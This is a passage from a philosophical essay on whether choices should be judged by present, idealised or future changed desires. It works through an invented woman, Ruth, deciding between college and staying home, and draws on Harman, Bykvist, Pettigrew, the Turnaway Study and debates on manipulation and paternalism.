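Requiring all the ideal selves to agree avoids the need for a voting rule, but one eccentric self can prevent agreement. If ideal selves may give up any of Greenie's desires, one self might care only about money and be happy to dump the waste. To keep the advice useful, we have to say which selves count. If we exclude those who have lost too many of Greenie's values, we again need a way to measure how close each self is to Greenie.

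For the choices that remain open, we could say that several options are rational. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks this is normally the case. Horne is comfortable enough with this answer for a single morning, when it hardly matters whether you read a novel or go for a run. Tossing a coin is a sensible way to choose between two breakfast cereals but seems a careless way to choose between two lives. Chang, whom Horne quotes, thinks it would make "a travesty of the human condition" if all our choices were arbitrary in this way.

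But a choice can be careful even if another choice would also have been rational. Greenie can spend a year visiting research stations, choose marine biology for its merits, and admit that she couldn't weigh them against the merits of conservation.

The permissive view also faces a more practical difficulty. Suppose Greenie leaves a job in marine biology for one in conservation, then leaves that for a job exactly like her first except that it pays less. If the two careers are incomparable, neither move was a mistake on its own, but she has ended up with a worse job than she started with. To avoid this, she has to take account of her earlier choices, as Horne's answer about switching allows. The permissive view can be kept if it adds this requirement, and it seems the most honest response when a person's ideal selves really disagree.

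### The dispute about an inner rational agent

Welfare economists have a similar dispute about whether people have hidden preferences that a good procedure could recover. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. An economist who wants to give people what they prefer can't tell from his choices which he prefers. Many behavioural economists have treated such inconsistencies as errors and tried to work out what people would choose without them.

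Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a person with consistent preferences whose psychology interferes with acting on them. They deny that we have good reason to believe in one. The customer may know exactly what cake and fruit do for him and reason without error, yet still find each more attractive when it is in front. Even after we remove every error, his preference may still depend on how the counter is arranged. Sugden and Ben McQuillin add that economists can't say what "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" mean without making value judgements.

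Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends informed preferences by setting a lower standard for them than for ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He agrees that a theory based on ideal preferences is untenable. Informed preferences are those people are able to form from accurate information and careful judgement. They needn't be perfectly informed or consistent, and how much information someone needs may vary with the choice.

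This definition doesn't require us to imagine anyone who can appreciate every possible life. An economist can find out whether customers still choose the cake after a week of thinking about their diets, and may learn enough to decide where to put it. But someone has to decide how much information is enough, and in some cases whether a preference counts as informed depends on that decision. Ruth's preference for staying is informed if she needs only facts about college, but it might not be if she also needs to spend a term there. Fumagalli can say that a choice as important as hers calls for more information than a choice of dessert, though this doesn't tell us exactly how much.

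### Whether present desires do better

The problems with idealisation make it tempting to go back to the desires people actually have. Each of us has only one actual self at a time, so there are no disagreements between selves to settle. According to Gert, the strengths of our desires should then give a fairly definite answer.

But the strengths of actual desires may be indeterminate too. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student during the German occupation of France who wanted to stay with his mother and also to leave and join the Free French. Sartre thought the student could measure his love for his mother only by acting on it. Staying would show that he loved her enough to stay. Before he chose, there may have been no fact about which desire was stronger.

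It is also unclear what strength is. It could mean how intense a desire feels, how much it pushes someone to act, or how much she would give up to satisfy it. A smoker may crave a cigarette far more intensely than she wants to live to see her grandchildren, yet be willing to give up more to see them than to smoke. Decision theorists avoid this problem by measuring utility through choices between gambles. But that gives an exact number only if a person has exact preferences about gambles. Someone who says that an outcome is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best one might have said 70 or 90 on another day, or if asked differently. The customer with the cake already lacks exact preferences before anyone tries to improve them.

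Ruth's figures are exact because her case is invented. If each is accurate only to within 1.5 points, her present desires still favour staying, since the lowest figure for staying is 6.5 and the highest for studying is 4.5. If she knew the facts, staying would range from 5.5 to 8.5 and studying from 3.5 to 6.5. These ranges overlap, so the facts-only version of the informed-desire account may no longer recommend staying. Present desires give the firmer answer because the gap between the options is larger, but this is partly because Ruth knows so little about college.

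The present-desire account therefore has fewer sources of indeterminacy, but it still has some. Where it is more determinate, that is no reason to think it is right, since a definite answer can be wrong.

### Ruth's choice among her ideal selves

Letting the actual person choose is the most attractive remedy for Greenie, but it works badly for Ruth. Suppose she has two ideal selves who both know all the facts and have coherent desires. One still believes that women shouldn't study and wants Ruth to stay. The other has given up that belief and wants her to go to college. On Horne's proposal, Ruth at 20 decides which to trust.

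She has to decide using her present desires and values, and her upbringing has made her rate staying far above studying. She will probably see the woman who stays as a wiser version of herself, and may see the one who goes to college as a warning. Her decision therefore still depends on the preferences that oppression shaped, which critics wanted the idealisation to check.

Horne could repeat that Ruth can't choose badly, because both ideal selves are fully informed and coherent. But here they differ mainly over what the community taught her about women. If Ruth uses that teaching to choose between them, she assumes an answer to the question on which they disagree.

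Ruth, like Greenie, might surprise us. If she has been borrowing books in secret, she may recognise something of herself in the woman at college and trust her. But if she has no interest in books, Horne's proposal implies that she should stay. We could ask her to set aside the preferences that oppression has shaped before she chooses. But we would need a test like Enoch's to identify them, and she might then have too few preferences left to base a choice on.

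The other remedies don't reliably help her either. The ideal self closest to the actual Ruth is probably the one who keeps the outlook she was raised with. The result of a vote among her ideal selves depends on how many with other outlooks we include. If we count only what her ideal selves agree on, we learn nothing about whether she should study. If we accept that several choices are rational, Ruth can go to college or stay without making a mistake. But the deferential wife can then also go on deferring, as long as one of her ideal selves would do the same.

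## Whether later approval shows that a choice was rational

Ruth at 20 can be sure that at 30 she will be glad of her decision. People often treat a forecast like this as a reason to act. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to spend an evening writing a paper or watching a film. She realises that if she writes, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should write. "Glad" here means that, all things considered, she will prefer what she did to what she would otherwise have done, not that she will have a pleasant feeling.

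Ruth could use this reasoning to argue both that she should stay and that she should study, so it must go wrong at least some of the time, even though it looks good.

### Being glad of something one should not have done

Some cases where later approval fails to show that a choice was rational are easy to explain. A drug might warp someone's judgement so badly that she makes ruinous choices and is delighted with them. Misleading evidence might convince a returning explorer that an expedition was worth the expense. Harman excludes such cases by requiring that the later preference be reasonable and not rest on misleading evidence.

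Harman's main examples meet that requirement. In one, a girl of 14 is thinking of having a baby. Having one now would make it harder for her to get a good education, and she would be a better mother if she waited. But she knows that if she has the baby now, she will love him and won't wish she had waited. In the other, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether he should have a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted device that would let him understand speech. They expect that if he grows up deaf, his deafness will shape his character and friendships, and that they will love the man he becomes and not wish him different. Harman thinks these predictions are correct and the later preferences reasonable. It still doesn't follow that the girl should have a baby now or that Stevie's parents should refuse the implant.

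The inference seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. The principle is that you should prefer something now if you reasonably believe that you will reasonably prefer it in the future and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge their value.

A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will reasonably be 90 per cent confident that it will rain on Saturday, you should arguably be that confident today. You can treat your later self as an expert because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about Saturday's weather won't change. Desires would work the same way if they always aimed at what was best, but Harman denies that they do.

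Harman argues that the young mother may see clearly that waiting would have been better, so the principle can't be defended by saying that love has clouded her judgement. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, loved that child just as much and been under less strain. She still prefers that her own son exists, and it would be odd to call her unreasonable. She needn't have learned anything new about whether people should have babies at 14. Her attachment to her son makes her preference reasonable, and she had no such attachment when she made the choice, because he didn't exist yet.

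Ruth might draw the more modest conclusion that either choice is reasonable because she will be glad either way. Harman rejects this too. If the girl waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad of that as well, but having a baby at 14 would still have been unreasonable.

Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is rational. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would find the thought of life without it unbearable, but if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent. She would approve more strongly of having the child, even though that was the worse choice.

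Harman's example of Stevie depends on the assumption that being deaf takes away more than it gives, so his parents should choose the implant. She acknowledges that this is controversial. Like Barnes, she doesn't think that a deaf person who is glad to be deaf must be misguided, but she denies that this preference shows that being deaf is no worse than hearing.

To refute Reflection for Desires, though, she needs only the weaker claim that Stevie's parents aren't required to prefer leaving him deaf. People who think either choice is acceptable can agree. She needs the stronger premise to show that someone can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way she should care about. The example of the 14-year-old is enough to support her criticism of the inference without Stevie's case.

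Harman thinks we should take our forecasts of later gladness into account. She will be glad tomorrow that she wrote her paper because writing it is the better way to spend the evening. Her later gladness is evidence that she should write, but it doesn't make writing the right choice. It stops being good evidence if she knows it would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

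Both problems could affect Ruth. If she stays, by 30 she may have children whom she wouldn't give up for any degree. If she studies, she may be unable to imagine herself as a woman who never left home. We could try to separate her attachment from her judgement by asking what she would tell another girl of 20. The young mother can adore her son and still advise her daughter to wait. If Ruth, as a graduate, would advise other girls to study, she must think college has something to offer besides the people she happened to meet there. But if she had stayed, she might just as readily advise them to stay.

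### How people feel about the outcome they got

The Turnaway Study, which Diana Greene Foster led at the University of California, San Francisco, provides some evidence on whether people come to approve of either outcome. From 2008 to 2010, the researchers recruited nearly 1,000 women seeking abortions at 30 clinics in the United States. Some were just within the clinic's time limit and had the abortion, while others were just past it and the clinic turned them away. A third group had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. The researchers interviewed the women every six months for five years.

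*The Turnaway Study* (Foster 2020) reports that 65 per cent of the women whom clinics had turned away still wished a week later that they could have had the abortion. That figure fell to 12 per cent after the birth and 4 per cent after five years. *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari, Foster and colleagues 2020) estimates that 97.5 per cent of the women who had the abortion thought a week later that it had been the right decision, and 99 per cent thought so after five years.

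Very few women in either group later wished for the other outcome, as Harman would expect. This suggests that people can come to approve of even an outcome they tried to avoid, so we can't tell from the women's answers which outcome was better for them.

The comparison has several limits. Only about 38 per cent of the eligible women agreed to take part, and many left before the end. The questions also differed, since a woman who no longer wishes she had had an abortion needn't think the clinic was right to refuse her. She may also find it hard to tell an interviewer that she wishes her child had not been born. Because the clinics had turned these women away, their answers show that people can come to accept an outcome, not that they approve of a choice they made.

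People may also value a situation less once they have left it. A colostomy is an operation that brings part of the bowel through the wall of the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith, Ryan Sherriff, Laura Damschroder and colleagues compared how current patients, former patients and members of the public valued life with a colostomy. They asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest without one. On this measure, someone who would give up two years out of ten values life with a colostomy at 0.8, where 1 is full health.

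Current patients valued life with a colostomy more highly than either the public or former patients did. The public may not realise how well people adapt, but former patients had lived with a colostomy themselves, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference. Some of the current patients' approval may depend on still being in the situation, which is a reason for caution about what Ruth will say at 30 about the only life she has known as an adult.

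However, the groups consisted of different people. Patients whose surgeons could reverse the operation may have had a colostomy for only a short time, soon after a serious illness, and never have adapted to it. They may also have remembered it inaccurately. So we can't conclude that the current patients were deceiving themselves. A colostomy also probably changes what people care about much less than ten years of education would.

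### Lives that change the standard for judging them

If current and former patients value the same life differently, anyone who measures well-being by people's preferences has to decide whose preferences count. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) raises this problem for a single person. A philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he chooses. The person who will regret his choice whether he marries or stays single has a similar problem, because marriage would raise his standards for what a marriage should be.

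Bykvist shows that two principles we might hope to combine to settle such cases can contradict each other. On the first, a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while living it. On the second, life A is better for you than life B if you would prefer A whichever of them you were living. Both are attractive to someone who thinks that our good depends on what we want. In Bykvist's example, a positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that she is against it, and zero that she is indifferent.

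| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives A | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A to B whichever life she lives, so A should be better for her. But she would be indifferent to A while living it, so A isn't good for her, and she would favour B while living it, so B is good for her. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is. This contradiction depends only on the order of the numbers in each row and whether they are above zero, not on a common scale for her two possible selves.

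Better information won't always remove the conflict. A man who wants to marry only if he will go on wanting to be married may change his mind when he learns that he won't. But people's ideals often don't depend on this condition. If you want to be honest in 20 years, you probably want that even if you become dishonest by then and no longer care. Two possible selves could know all the facts and still have different ideals.

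Bykvist also rejects the proposal to judge the options by whichever preferences the person turns out to have. The fiddler's life would then be best for the philosopher only if he became a fiddler. He would need to know what he would do before he could work out what was best, and by then he would have nothing left to decide.

His own solution is to give up the principle about preferring A in both lives. Each possible self's preferences count only in judging the life that self would lead. We compare how much the person would favour A while living A (0) with how much she would favour B while living B (6). B is therefore better for her. By the same reasoning, we should ask current patients, not former ones, how good life with a colostomy is for the people who have one.

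This comparison favours college for Ruth by one point. Bykvist doesn't need a common scale when a person would like one life and dislike the other, but Ruth would like both, so he needs one here. He thinks we compare strengths of desire all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. We do, but usually when the difference is large, and everyday judgement isn't enough to establish a difference of one point in ten.

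To keep the problem manageable, Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. This leaves out the conflict between Ruth at 20 and Ruth at 30, because if she goes to college, she will start out preferring to be at home.

### What becomes good for someone who adapts

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the time from which we assess it. A transformative experience may lead someone to develop such a preference. Once she has changed, what she now prefers may be better for her than the alternatives. Before the change, however, she might have been better off having a different transformative experience that didn't lead her to adapt. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended theories of well-being,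 including those not based on desires.

Suppose that Ruth stays and is content at 30. If she then left for college, she would give up a life she loved for one that meant little to her. But this wouldn't show that she was right to stay at 20, because at that age she could still have become someone for whom college was good. So a friend could reasonably urge her to go when she is 20 and drop the subject when she is 30.

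Harman holds that the young mother's preference is reasonable even if her life would have been better had she waited. Terlazzo goes further and claims that what a person has adapted to can become better for her. We can therefore question how Ruth came to be content at 30 without calling her contentment false.

We still have to decide how strong the objection to staying is when Ruth is 20. It might be strong on a theory that gives weight to education in itself. If only Ruth's later desires count, the objection again rests on the graduate's desires alone. Ruth at 20 doesn't share those desires, so we need to know how much they should matter to her now.

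### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew bases his weighted average on comparing a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who decides for all of them and will later hand over to a successor. She should use her own beliefs about what will happen, but average the values of all the selves.

On this view, whether you will be glad you made a choice is the wrong thing to consider. Pettigrew imagines a laboratory cafeteria that offers two set menus. One is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The other is a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. If you choose the ice cream menu, you will be glad you didn't get the sorbet, and if you choose the sorbet menu, you will wish you had the ice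 cream. But you should obviously choose the sorbet menu, because you will love the sorbet and would hate the ice cream.

This part of the proposal agrees with Bykvist that what matters is how much each later self would value what she gets. Pettigrew adds the present self's values, which he thinks the inference also ignores. He therefore considers the inference mistaken even in the case of the paper and the film, unless we add that the writer's present preference for the film is too weak to outweigh the later benefit. Harman can reply that she was offering evidence, not a proof, and that the missing premises are usually true in ordinary cases like this one.

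Let w be the weight on Ruth's present self at 20 and 1 − w the weight on her later self at 30, leaving out her past selves for now. Staying averages 8 whatever the weights, and studying averages 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w, so studying scores higher only if w is below one sixth. If both selves count equally, studying scores only 6. If Ruth at 20 has a tenth of the weight, it scores 8.4.

These figures assume that college is certain to change Ruth. If she thinks it will change her with probability q, and that she will otherwise still rate studying 3, the average for studying falls to 3 + 6q(1 − w). Even if her present self has no weight, studying has the higher average only if q is greater than five sixths. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a survey in which about a fifth of parents regretted becoming parents. If a fifth of the women who left Ruth's community for college never came to like it, the average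 for studying could be at most 7.8. Paul would also question whether Ruth, at 20, could know what the 9 stands for.

Philosophers who judge choices by present desires would set w at 1. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss an argument for this in which Luke realises that he will want to retire and go fishing when he is older, which makes him want to save more now. His present desires already take his future ones into account, so adding the future ones separately would count them twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people can also be hostile to their future selves. If Luke despised a life spent fishing, he might save less so that his older self couldn't afford it.

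Ruth's present ratings may or may not already count her later self's interests in favour of studying. She might give studying a 3 after taking into account that she would come to love it. Adding the graduate's 9 would then count the same pleasure twice. But she might instead give it a 3 because she can't stand the thought of becoming a woman who loves it. In that case she hasn't yet counted her later self's interests in favour of studying, and may even have counted them against it.

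### What could fix the weight

We might try to avoid choosing a weight by counting every year of Ruth's life equally. Suppose she lives to 80 and we start counting at 20. If she goes to college and keeps her present outlook until she is 30, she will rate studying 3 for ten years and 9 for fifty. The average is 8, the same as for staying. If she changes at 25, studying averages 8.5, which is better than staying. If we also count her teens, when she presumably wanted to stay, the balance moves back towards staying. So equal weights don't give a clear answer unless we know how quickly she would change and which years to include.

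Pettigrew's more serious objection to equal weights is that they make it too easy to justify giving up one's values. For example, a woman in an unjust society can either protest, which would make it slightly fairer, or teach herself to like it as it is. If she protests, her past, present and future selves all rate the result 4. If she teaches herself to like injustice, her past and present selves rate the result 2, but her future self rates it 9. The averages are 4 for protesting and about 4.3 for adapting. Under equal weights, she should therefore adapt, a conclusion Pettigrew finds intolerable.

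Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. Parfit illustrated the idea with a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who arranges for his land to go to the peasants when he inherits it. He knows that he may lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise not to cancel the arrangement even if he later asks her to. Years later, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought that she should refuse, because the older man's values are so different that he can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Pettigrew takes this as support for giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are far from our present ones.

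This helps the woman who might learn to like injustice, but it makes college harder to justify for Ruth. The graduate's ratings nearly reverse the ones Ruth gives at 20, so they should get little weight. Ruth's upbringing therefore affects the result twice. It led her to rate studying a 3, and it made the woman who would rate it a 9 seem like a stranger.

Our sympathy for the nobleman may also depend on admiring his ideals. Suppose Ruth made her mother promise never to help her leave the community, whatever she said later. If Ruth then changed her mind at 30 and asked for help, most people would probably want her mother to help. Ruth could have changed as much as the nobleman did, so if we judge the cases differently, we are relying on a view about whose values are better.

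Shared memories and beliefs also connect one self to another. These connections usually fade with time, and Pettigrew thinks this can be a reason to discount selves in the distant future. He also thinks gratitude can be a reason to give weight to what a past self wanted, at least where that self made sacrifices from which the present one benefits. Brandt, by contrast, thought it would be strange to decide what to do now partly by what one wanted ten years ago. If Ruth at 16 had studied at night to win her college place and later lost interest, Ruth at 20 might owe her earlier self something. But people often can't remember how strongly they once wanted things. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that mothers may remember that giving birth was painful without being able to recall how the pain felt.

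Ruth cannot tell from any of these considerations whether w should be above or below one sixth. Pettigrew accepts that something like a moral duty to her other selves would limit the weights she may choose, but says it "leaves a lot of wiggle room". Strohmaier and Messerli question whether such duties belong in a theory of rational choice. Someone who doubted that there were any moral truths could apparently still decide rationally whether to have children.

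Ullmann-Margalit suggests another way to choose between selves, by asking which preferences Ruth would prefer to have. Someone with an addiction may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. Ruth might similarly wish she could enjoy studying, even though she doesn't expect to. But Strohmaier and Messerli note that preferences of this kind can change too. At 20, Ruth may want to remain someone with no wish to study, while as a graduate she would be glad to have lost that preference, so the two selves would still disagree.

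Ruth could also set w by how much she now cares about the woman she would become, but the answer would then depend on her concerns at 20. If she cares enough about that woman's happiness to set w at a tenth, she will go to college. If she doesn't care, she will stay, and the graduate's approval won't give her a reason to change her mind.

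## Whether judging by changed desires permits manipulation

Suppose Ruth's brother has a drug that would make her love staring at a wall. After one dose, she would rate that life 10 and every other life 0, and she would be grateful to him for the rest of her life. Anyone who judges choices by changed desires has to explain why this doesn't give her a reason at age 20 to spend her life staring at a wall, or permit her brother to put the drug in her tea.

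### The argument from conditioning

Manipulation is changing what someone wants or believes by means that bypass or subvert her reasoning. A critic of changed desires can argue as follows:

1. A choice is rational for a person if some change in her would make her want it.
2. Every change counts, whatever causes it.
3. With enough conditioning, or a strong enough drug, a person could come to want almost anything.
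4. So almost any choice is rational for her.

The conclusion is absurd, and it is hard to rule out a drug like the one Ruth's brother has. So anyone who accepts the opening premise has to say that only some changes in desire count.

Defenders of the conversion account don't have to accept that premise. They can say that some changes reveal reasons while others make a person see less clearly. McDowell had in mind only converts who were "considering matters aright". But Faulkner leaves that requirement out, and the drug would meet all three of his conditions for a full conversion. Ruth couldn't have reasoned her way to loving the wall, she wouldn't have chosen the change, and her old concerns would no longer make sense to her. So the fact that a conversion would make someone want to do something can't by itself show that she has a reason to do it.

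Isaiah Berlin warned of a political version of this mistake in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. He distinguished negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, which is control over one's own life. People who value positive freedom often add that a person's rational or "real" self should be in control, not her passing impulses. A ruler who thinks he knows what that self wants can then force her to do it and tell her that she is freer.

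Berlin accepted that people are sometimes blind to their own good, and that coercing them might then benefit them. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion because, deep down, they want what the ruler wants for them. That claim confuses what a person would choose if she were different with what she actually chooses. If officials dragged Ruth off to college, they might tell her that her real self, the graduate she would become, had agreed. But the graduate doesn't exist yet, and Ruth's elders could just as well lock her in at home and claim the agreement of the contented woman she would become if she stayed.

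### Parents who count on later approval

Parents can't avoid shaping what their children will want, so their decisions may offer a defence of acting on someone's expected future approval. Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see that they were wise. A boy who hates piano lessons may be grateful at 25 that his mother made him go.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when "you'll be glad I did it" justifies what we do to someone else. Harman, who discussed "I'll be glad I did it", asked what a person should do all things considered. Howard asks whether an action is a morally permissible way to treat a particular person, even if something else would be better.

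The later approval must be of the decision, not just its result. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's small college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the parent was wrong to gamble.

Howard sees much merit in Dworkin's wager. It makes parents think about what their particular child will come to care about, which helps when people disagree about what is best for children in general. It also lets parents learn from others. Hearing parents may be unable to imagine growing up deaf, but they can ask deaf adults whether they are glad of their own parents' choices.

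But the wager seems to justify too much. The journalist A. J. Liebling told a supposedly true story about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it. Even if the father could predict this gratitude, he was obviously wrong to break the boy's legs.

John Rawls used a similar case about an adult. In Howard's version, a psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as electric shocks, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief and adopt another. She will later sincerely accept the new belief and approve of the treatment. Rawls thought that her later approval had no bearing on whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. The psychiatrist can say that he may treat her because she will be glad, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have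 treated her. This explains what would cause her approval, but it doesn't justify the treatment.

Howard nevertheless thinks that Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, often including things other people did to us without asking. If the treatment merely implants the patient's approval, that approval counts for little. But if she develops new values over time and can defend both them and the treatment with her own reasons, Howard thinks her approval can carry some weight, as it does when an adult approves of lessons she once dreaded.

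The comparison with children is limited, because a young child has no settled outlook to override and somebody has to decide how to bring her up, whereas the patient already has a considered view and can say no. Rawls held that whoever acts for people who can't decide for themselves must be able to argue that they will agree once they have developed or recovered their reason, and must also follow their settled preferences where these are known. He therefore treated later agreement as necessary but not sufficient to justify an intervention. Howard similarly thinks that predicted approval never justifies an action by itself.

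Her remedy is to ask how the person would feel about every relevant option, not just the one we favour. The clown's son will be glad whether or not his father breaks his legs. But the father would be breaking them to fit the boy for one career while limiting his chances in others, and people with few options often persuade themselves that they like what they have. He should therefore suspect that his son's gratitude would be like the fox's contempt for the grapes. He has no such reason to doubt his son's gladness if he leaves the legs alone. Howard points out that the father can follow this reasoning even though he loves being a clown, because he needn't first agree that a comic walk is worse than an ordinary one.

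The case of Stevie, the deaf baby, is different. He would reasonably be glad with or without the implant, and Howard thinks his mother can reasonably deny that deafness narrows what he could do with his life, even if it makes some things harder. His future attitudes therefore don't settle the matter, and his mother has to decide on other grounds, though she can still choose wrongly. She can't just ask which choice would make him gladder, because each choice would also change the values he would judge it by.

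Future attitudes can also count equally against both options. Milo, the hero of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Howard thinks predicted attitudes are most useful when someone would reasonably be glad of one option and reasonably regret the other.

One difficulty with Howard's treatment of the clown is that all serious training narrows a child's options. A girl who practises the violin for five hours a day gives up many other things she might have been good at, and she too may tell herself that she never wanted them. Few people think her parents have done anything like what the clown's father did. The amount of narrowing must matter, and so must the pain, which Howard sets aside so that her argument won't depend on it.

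Ruth would be glad of either choice, so her future attitudes don't help her decide between them unless one of the two lives would leave her with far fewer options. Staying probably would, since a graduate has more ways to support herself. But if her family would never see her again, going to college would cut her off from everyone she knows, and her gladness as a graduate might also be partly a way of coping.

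### Four limits on which changes count

Someone who wants to accept some changed desires, but not those the drug produces, could limit how the change happens. The change might have to come from the person's response to reasons, or she might have to agree to it beforehand. Or her approval might not count if someone else merely implanted it, or if she would have approved equally of the alternatives. These limits rule out different ways of changing people.

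A captor who brainwashes someone keeps her isolated and exhausted, punishes doubt and repeats a doctrine until she sincerely believes it. Teachers also change what their pupils believe and want, often without asking them.

Faulkner describes two ways of converting people who can't reason their way to your outlook. You can proclaim it, as a preacher does, and hope they have a revelation when they hear it. Or you can draw them into your way of living. Alasdair MacIntyre imagined bribing a clever child with candy to play chess. At first the child has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it, but with luck she comes to enjoy the skill and competition for their own sake. Montaigne gave his servant full charge of his purse, hoping that this reckless trust would oblige the man to be honest.

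Blame can work in a similar way. In Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, an officer repeatedly lends army money to a merchant, Trifonov, who returns it each time with interest and a present. When the officer is about to lose his command, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies ever having received any money. Faulkner supposes that the officer had trusted him as a friend. In blaming Trifonov, the officer treats him as if he already recognised what friendship requires. If Trifonov wants the officer's respect, he might come to recognise it. The blame might also fail, and Trifonov might go on thinking the officer a fool.

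In the feminist consciousness-raising groups that spread in the United States from the late 1960s, women compared their experiences of work, marriage and housework. A woman who had blamed herself for being unhappy at home might find that others were unhappy for the same reasons, and begin to see her situation as unjust.

| Way of changing someone | Responds to reasons | Agrees beforehand | Approval more than implanted | Would regret the alternative |
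|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwashing | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Schooling | Increasingly with age | Rarely | Usually | Not always |
| Preaching | Disputed | Perhaps to listening | Disputed | Not always |
| Candy, trust or blame | Later, if it works | Rarely | Usually | Not always |
| Consciousness-raising | Usually | To the discussion | Usually | Not always |

The best explanation of what is wrong with brainwashing is that the captive's beliefs don't change in response to reasons. The captor could have used the same methods to instil the opposite doctrine, so the captive's belief doesn't depend on whether the doctrine is true. A teacher who welcomes questions can't so easily instil a false doctrine, because her pupils may find the errors in it. But if responding to reasons means being persuaded by what one already accepts, then requiring it excludes every conversion, and the conversion account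 no longer applies to any case.

A defender can instead consider the outlook a person ends up with. Candy is no reason to love chess, but once the child loves it, her attitude depends on what the game is like, and she might lose interest if she learned that whoever moves first can always win. Ruth's love of the wall would fail this test, because nothing she learned about the wall could weaken it. Saul is a harder case because he didn't reason his way to his new faith, but afterwards he could give reasons that other Christians found convincing. Similarly, Ruth at 30 could give reasons for her outlook whichever life she had chosen, and her other possible self would reject them. So the test excludes the crude cases, but we can't use it to decide which of two thoughtful people has changed for the better.

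A consciousness-raising group responds to reasons if a member can say that her marriage is happy and the others take her seriously. If they treat every such remark as proof of how deeply men have deceived her, they have stopped responding to reasons, whether or not they are right about marriage. Some feminists denied that women needed to be cured of a delusion. The Redstockings, a group in New York, declared in 1969 that women submitted because of daily pressure from men, not because of brainwashing. On that view, which resembles Baber's account of Vasanti, the discussions may show women the pressures they face without changing what they most want.

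A rule that people must agree before others change their desires would protect Rawls's patient, and Ruth if her brother wanted to drug her tea. Agreement can also make it permissible to bypass someone's reasoning. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her has little reason to complain if it works. But children don't agree to learn to read, and Montaigne's servant never agreed to become honest, and the lack of agreement alone doesn't seem to give either a complaint. Adults may also agree to a method without agreeing to its result, as when a woman joins a discussion group and the discussions leave her dissatisfied with her marriage.

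Agreement also doesn't show whether a change helps someone recognize reasons. Saul didn't agree to his conversion, but if Christianity is true, it led him to see the truth. The smoker agreed to be hypnotized, but her disgust taught her nothing about cigarettes. Her agreement matters because it gives the hypnotist permission. A defender of the conversion account needs another way to tell which changes reveal reasons.

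A thorough captor can easily evade the requirement that approval be more than implanted. He can instil arguments along with the doctrine, so that his captive can defend her approval at length. Waiting several years won't help if she spends them among people who share the doctrine. It may be better to ask whether her approval would survive learning how she came by it. Most adults wouldn't mind learning exactly how they were taught to read, and the chess player can laugh about the candy. Montaigne's servant might feel used if he learned that his master's trust was a method. But a captive's approval may survive this test too, since she may be grateful even for the sleepless nights, as the clown was for his broken legs.

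The captive's case is clearer when we compare the alternatives. If her captor had left her alone, she wouldn't have regretted it, so her gratitude doesn't show that he was right. But the same is true of much harmless upbringing. People who grow up speaking French are usually glad of it, and they would have been just as glad to grow up speaking Dutch. Many adults never learned the piano and don't mind. If parents could teach a child only what she would regret not learning, they could teach her very little. If someone would approve of either option, her approval is no evidence for either, but there may be other good reasons for choosing one.

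### What is good for her and what others may do

A change can be good for Ruth even if nobody else may impose it on her. The fear that changed desires justify manipulation depends largely on assuming otherwise. Suppose Ruth's brother kidnaps her and keeps her under guard at a distant college. She comes to love studying, and she is right to, because she had a good reason to study that she couldn't see at home. Her brother has still wronged her, and she can consistently be glad that she studied and want him to go to prison.

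Dworkin (1971), in *Paternalism*, defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's freedom for the sake of her own good, happiness or values. He starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's freedom only to protect themselves or others. A follower of Mill can agree that college would be good for Ruth, and even that she has a reason to go that she can't recognise, and still deny that anyone may make her go. Drugging her tea might not count as interfering with her actions, since she could still do whatever she wanted. But it seems at least as bad as forcing her, because it would leave her with no wish to resist.

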